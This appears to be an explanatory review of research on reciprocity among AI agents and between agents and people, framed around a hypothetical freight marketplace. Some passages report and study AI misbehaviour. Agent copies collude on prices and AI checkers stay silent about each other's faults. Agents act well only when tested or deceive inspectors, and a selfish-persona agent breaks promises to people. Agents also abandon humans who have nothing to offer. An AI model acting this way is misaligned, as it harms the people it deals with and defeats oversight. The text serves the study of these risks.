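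In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players. As the stated similarity rose, they argued more often that the other player would reason as they did, and did so in up to 96 per cent of answers. This looks like instrumental cooperation. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, which is a reason to defect under causal decision theory.

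The models were also easy to mislead. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but wasn't available, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores based on random noise. A cheat could exploit such an agent by supplying a high score and then defecting. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference.

Similarity was a weaker basis for cooperation in groups. If each of three other agents independently has a 90 per cent chance of matching a given agent, the chance that all three match it is 73 per cent.

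Even if the furniture maker's agent and the haulier's run on the same model, one agent's behaviour may be a poor guide to the other's, because their prompts give them different goals. One is buying and the other is selling. Kundu and colleagues point out that agents are exact copies only if they share the same instructions and surrounding code as well as the same model. A high score on general tests wouldn't establish that both agents will keep this deal.

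### Programs that read each other's code

An agent that can read its partner's code has less need to guess what its partner will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea of program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's code before it chooses. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

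Tennenholtz's example, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a single round of the donation game, we can compare it with a program that always withholds.

| | The other submits CliqueBot | The other always withholds |
|---|---|---|
| You submit CliqueBot | 2 each | 0 each |
| You always withhold | 0 each | 0 each |

CliqueBot gives nothing to any program that differs from it, so a player who replaces CliqueBot with another program can earn at most 0. Two CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate without a second meeting, a record or any trust. This doesn't depend on which decision theory is right, because replacing one program causes the other to act differently. But two programs that always withhold are also in equilibrium, so the players still need to settle on the better pair.

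CliqueBot is fragile because an extra space in the code is enough to end cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a sturdier program, which has a small chance of cooperating outright and otherwise simulates the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one simulation cooperates outright and the rest copy it. If the chance is 10 per cent each time, this takes ten steps on average.

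Another program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other. Duclaux and colleagues have confirmed such results with proof-checking software. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) warns that even experts find these outcomes hard to predict. Some pairs of programs cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and vice versa.

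An LLM's weights are far too complex for proofs of this kind, but an LLM agent can write a short program and let it make the choice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents submitted strategies as Python programs and adapted them to their opponents' code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) replaces code with strategies written in prose, which an LLM interprets. The paper describes a 2013 tournament where analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. A stray space won't make a prose strategy fail, but an LLM may misread the strategy.

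On the freight marketplace, the haulier's agent could submit a program that holds the space only if the furniture maker's program pays on time. This would work much like the contracts and mediators in CoopEval, as long as the marketplace binds both agents to their programs.

Agents could use the same abilities to collude. Two hauliers' agents that recognise each other as copies could keep their prices high without exchanging messages. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion, because AI systems assigned to check one another could cooperate by staying silent about each other's faults. In their simulations, cooperation increased as programs learned more about their opponents. If the marketplace publishes each agent's configuration to make that agent's record more reliable, it may also make collusion easier.

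### One copy under three rules

The marketplace's rules also determine what a copy is. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) show this in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* by simulating the same technical act, copying an agent's route-planning skill, under three sets of rules.

| | New supplier | Licensed capacity | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copied skill? | The copy | The original agent | The copy |
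| Who has to do the task? | The copy | A temporary program with no account | The original and its successors jointly |
| Who gets paid? | The copy | The original agent | Whichever of them does the task |

Under the third set, the copy also takes on the original's standing commitments, but not the money in its account.

The simulation had 16 original agents, 16 exact copies and 8 customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks. The program found the same routes and finished at the same times under all three sets of rules. But the first and third sets produced 40 economic participants, while the second produced 24, plus 64 temporary programs that never held an account. So the technical facts about copying don't determine how many agents there are or which of them owes what.

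Gurney and Morstatter leave open whether a copy should inherit a reputation. If the haulier copies an agent with a bad record, treating the copy as a new supplier could give it a clean record. Under licensing, the original agent could keep the bad record along with its other rights and duties. Under succession, the marketplace would have to decide whether the record passes to the copy, as commitments do, or stays behind, as the money does.

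Gurney and Morstatter argue that the economic institutions we know are a small sample of those possible. Markets, firms and contracts suit beings who have private minds, learn skills instead of copying them, and each persist as one person. All human institutions come from participants with these limits, so however many we study, they amount to a single case as evidence of what is possible.

The simulation supports only part of this claim. It shows that unfamiliar rules can be written down and run, but it doesn't test whether they give anyone a reason to cooperate. Every task succeeded, so no group of successors was held responsible for a failure. Gurney and Morstatter also accept that a wider search may keep leading back to familiar institutions, which would suggest that these institutions are useful for more than dealing with human limits. A more informative simulation would let some copies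 break their deals and compare the penalties each set of rules imposed on their owners.

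## Would reciprocity hold between AI agents and people?

So far, the agents on the freight marketplace have dealt mainly with one another. Suppose a self-employed driver joins and trades without an agent. For reciprocity to work between her and the haulier's agent, she has to treat the agent as a partner worth repaying, and the agent has to repay her. Researchers have run experiments on how people treat agents, but they still rely mostly on argument to judge whether agents much more capable than people would repay them.

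### When a person has too little to offer

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that reciprocity between people and AI systems lasts only while people are useful. People often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, which have little to give in return. AI agents far more capable than us might likewise exchange favours with one another and leave us out.

Suppose that planning a route for the driver costs the haulier's agent £1 of computing time, and she returns the favour with a tip about a closed loading bay that saves the agent £3. In the condition w > c/b, c is the agent's £1 cost and b is the £3 it gets back, so helping her is worthwhile if w, the chance of another exchange, exceeds one third. If the agent can get the same information from roadside cameras for 50p, her tip is worth at most 50p and c/b rises to at least 2. A probability cannot exceed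 1, so the agent loses by helping her even if they are certain to meet again, however much the route is worth to her. Another agent that can still return £3 of help is still worth helping.

The cost of helping also matters, and greater ability could lower it. If the agent could plan her route for 10p, a 50p tip would be enough, because c/b would be 0.2. But if it could sell the same computing time for £5, helping her would cost £5. Reciprocity therefore fails only if the value of people's help falls faster than the cost of helping them.

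Hendrycks also discusses direct and indirect reciprocity together, although under indirect reciprocity the return comes from third parties. For example, someone who torments ravens may lose her friends' respect, even though no raven could repay her for being kind. Similarly, if other agents refused to trade with any agent that cheated people, the driver would have some protection even with nothing to offer. But this works only if the agents count mistreating people as bad conduct, and the theory does not guarantee that they would.

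### Kinship, groups and moral reasoning

Hendrycks considers whether other evolved supports of cooperation could protect people, and doubts that they would.

Kin selection favours helping relatives. Two copies of an agent share all their weights, so r = 1 and helping a copy is favoured whenever b exceeds c. The driver shares none of those weights, so kin selection doesn't favour helping the driver. Hendrycks points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. He states the condition backwards, requiring the cost-benefit ratio to exceed relatedness, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.

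Group selection would help people only if groups that included them did better than groups made up entirely of AI systems. It can also make groups more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and attack chimpanzees from other troops.

Hendrycks argues that if agents became more moral as they became more intelligent, this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and agents act on them. He thinks each assumption could fail. An agent that aimed to maximise total pleasure might conclude that replacing people with AI systems would increase it. Agents might also fail to do what they know is right, as people often do.

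A developer could still build an agent that helps people regardless of any return, but Hendrycks expects natural selection to work against such agents. Selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how widely each variant spreads. AI agents meet these conditions if companies copy and adapt the ones that perform best. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it may earn more and spread further. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it spreads the agent's design at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this.

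### Three replies to Hendrycks

One reply is that institutions can protect people who have nothing to offer. The driver doesn't need to be able to retaliate if the marketplace fines the haulier whenever its agent breaks a deal with her. *Institutional AI* offers some experimental support for this. In its market experiment, sanctions made AI-run firms collude less against customers who had no way to punish them. But those agents were not more capable than the system that policed them.

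Hendrycks himself considers institutions one of the more promising safeguards. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI agents that would restrain any agent trying to dominate the rest. It would fail if one agent became stronger than all the others combined, and the coalition might turn against people. He suggests making the spread of AI systems depend on people, but expects selection eventually to favour systems that get round this. Nobody has tested the proposal. His evidence for regulation comes from aviation, where deaths on US commercial flights fell by 95 per cent in twenty years. That shows how much regulation can achieve, but AI agents, unlike aircraft, might try to deceive their inspectors.

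Another reply is that training can give agents dispositions that don't depend on any return. An agent that values the driver's welfare for its own sake will help her even if b is zero. Perrault and Wilder's experiments provide some evidence that current models have such dispositions, since Claude Fable 5.1 was generous even in private. But the recipients were other AI instances, and the tested models' dispositions could change with the framing. Hendrycks adds that training can select only for conduct that the trainers see. Volkswagen's cars kept their emissions low during tests but not on the road, and an agent might similarly behave well only when tested.

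A third reply, from Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, challenges Hendrycks's claim that selection will give AI systems the drives for self-preservation and dominance that evolved creatures have. Boudry's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs* suggests domestication as a better comparison. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers could similarly select AI systems for helpfulness, even in a highly competitive race. This argument, like much of Hendrycks's case, rests on analogy, and the dispute continues. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* describes a paper on "Evolvable AI" in which three biologists and AI scholars disagree with him, and his exchange with them.

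Domestication protects the driver less than it seems to, because breeders select animals to suit themselves. A good guard dog is friendly to its owner and hostile to strangers. Likewise, the haulier will choose agents that earn it money, so an agent with no drive for dominance could still cheat the driver because cheating is profitable.

The best evidence on this point comes from Tewolde and colleagues, who simulated owners switching to the models that earned most. Cooperation nearly vanished without a mechanism to support it, but became almost complete with contracts. Selection by owners can therefore favour cooperation or destroy it, depending on the rules. However, every agent in the simulation had something to offer the others, and Hendrycks doubts that people will continue to have something to offer AI agents.

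### Changing only the label

For now, people have plenty to offer AI agents and their owners, and researchers can observe whether people cooperate with the agents. A simple way to test this is to keep the partner the same and change only what people believe about it.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Trust Collides*, had 30 people each play three repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 50 rounds, with the same payoffs as Axelrod's tournaments. They told participants that one opponent was a person, one a rule-based program and one an LLM, but all three were GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score. Participants earned money according to their points.

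| Declared partner | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|
| Human | 54.0% |
| LLM | 47.7% |
| Rule-based program | 47.5% |

With so few participants, the gap of about 6 points between the supposed human and the supposed LLM is imprecise, and the reported statistics are compatible with a true gap of about 1 to 12 points. The label may also have produced part of the gap indirectly. GPT-4 Turbo could respond to earlier moves, so people who began a little less cooperatively may have received less cooperation in return.

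The interviews suggest why the labels mattered. One participant said of the rule-based program that "it cannot actually obtain money", which makes repaying its favours seem pointless. Participants often defected early against this program to work out its pattern. Some were more careful with the supposed LLM because they feared it would remember them as defectors. When Jiang and colleagues asked whether a betrayal by the LLM or by the rule-based program was more morally blameworthy, 83 per cent chose the LLM. Participants therefore blamed the LLM more as they would a person, but they cooperated with it no more than with the program.

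In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied the effect of labelling a group member as human or AI. They analysed data from 236 people who played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and the program multiplied the group's contributions by 1.5 and shared the result equally. Players saw only the group's total contribution. The researchers described the bot as human to some groups and as AI to others. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round.

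Labelling the bot as an AI made little difference to how much people contributed, although the researchers had predicted that it would lower contributions. Under both labels, contributions started at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. The estimated difference between the labels was half a token, and the 90 per cent confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 4 tokens in either direction. When the others contributed 10 tokens more in one round, a participant typically contributed 1.4 tokens more in the next, and this response was about the same under both labels.

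Mutzner and colleagues conclude that behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation in mixed groups, but their evidence about behaviour is weaker than their evidence about identity. The bot's strategy was the only behaviour the researchers controlled, and it made no reliable difference to what people contributed. The rest of the evidence about behaviour is a correlation between people's contributions and what others had given before.

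The design also gave participants no way to reciprocate with the bot alone. Each token a participant withheld denied the bot 0.375 tokens and the other two people a combined 0.75, so participants could not give less to the bot without also giving less to the people.

### Changing how the agent behaves

Other experiments have found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap researchers call the machine penalty. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent's conduct could remove it. In their experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. If both players cooperated, they earned 70 points each, and if both defected, they earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10.

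Before each choice, the partners exchanged four short messages, two each. Some students played with other students and the rest with agents running on GPT-4. Each agent had one of three personas, which differed only in a short passage of the prompt. The table compares how much students cooperated in the half of the sessions where they knew whether their partners were people or machines.

| Persona | What the prompt told the agent to value | Its promises to cooperate | Students' cooperation, compared with human pairs |
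|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Both players' payoffs | Always kept | Lower by 0.52 standard deviations |
| Fair | Its own payoff first, but also fairness and the partner's payoff | Occasionally broken | No reliable difference |
| Selfish | Only its own payoff | Often broken | Lower by 0.97 standard deviations |

Results were similar in the other sessions, where students knew only that a partner might be either a human or a machine.

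Self-interest doesn't easily explain why students cooperated more with fair agents than with cooperative ones. A student earned 10 more points by defecting than by cooperating if the agent cooperated, and 30 more if the agent defected. If an agent that had always cooperated began to defect one time in ten, the average gain from defecting would rise from 10 points to 12, so a self-interested student would have slightly more reason to defect.

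Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents resemble people because they are willing to cooperate but will stop if a partner doesn't. Students who played with them also expected the most cooperation from other participants, so these agents seem to have established a norm. Students may instead see an agent that always cooperates as something to exploit. They cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, but this is a correlation, and the personas may have differed in other ways. A better test would make the cooperative agent break one promise in ten at random.

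### How the results fit together

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Jiang and colleagues found a small label effect when the supposed machine was a person's only partner. Mutzner and colleagues found none when it was one of four players and nobody could single it out. Mutzner and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which the penalty appeared when people believed that all their partners were machines. Letting players punish one another didn't close that gap, but letting them both reward and punish did.

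Wang and colleagues' fair agents may have needed to make a better impression than a person to receive the same treatment. Students rated them as more trustworthy, likable and cooperative than human partners, and agreed to cooperate with them more often. But students actually cooperated with them only about as much as with people, and generally broke more promises to agents than to humans.

People are therefore willing to cooperate with machines, and when they deal with an agent directly, its conduct seems to matter more than its label. But these experiments used one-off encounters, a few rounds in a group, or 50 rounds between a single pair of players, so they don't establish whether the driver would keep returning favours to the same agent for months.

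### Whether the agents would return it

The same experiments show little about whether agents would reciprocate with people. Mutzner and colleagues' bots followed fixed rules, and one matched the group only because the researchers had programmed it to. Jiang and colleagues examined how people treated GPT-4 Turbo, not how it treated them.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that a current LLM can cooperate with a person who has no chance to repay it, since their fair agents generally cooperated with students they would never meet again. But the same model generally defected when the prompt gave it the selfish persona. If the haulier changed the persona in the prompt, the driver would not see the change, and the agent's messages could remain just as friendly.

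An experiment could test whether an agent helps out of calculation or a more durable disposition by changing what a person can offer. Researchers could tell the haulier's agent that the driver will certainly return, keep the cost of helping her at £1, and lower the value of her tips from £3 to 50p. If the agent stops helping once a tip is worth less than £1, it is probably calculating, and Hendrycks's argument applies to it. If it continues, the researchers could repeat the experiment after instructing the agent to put the haulier's profit first and ensuring that no other trader would learn how it treated the driver.
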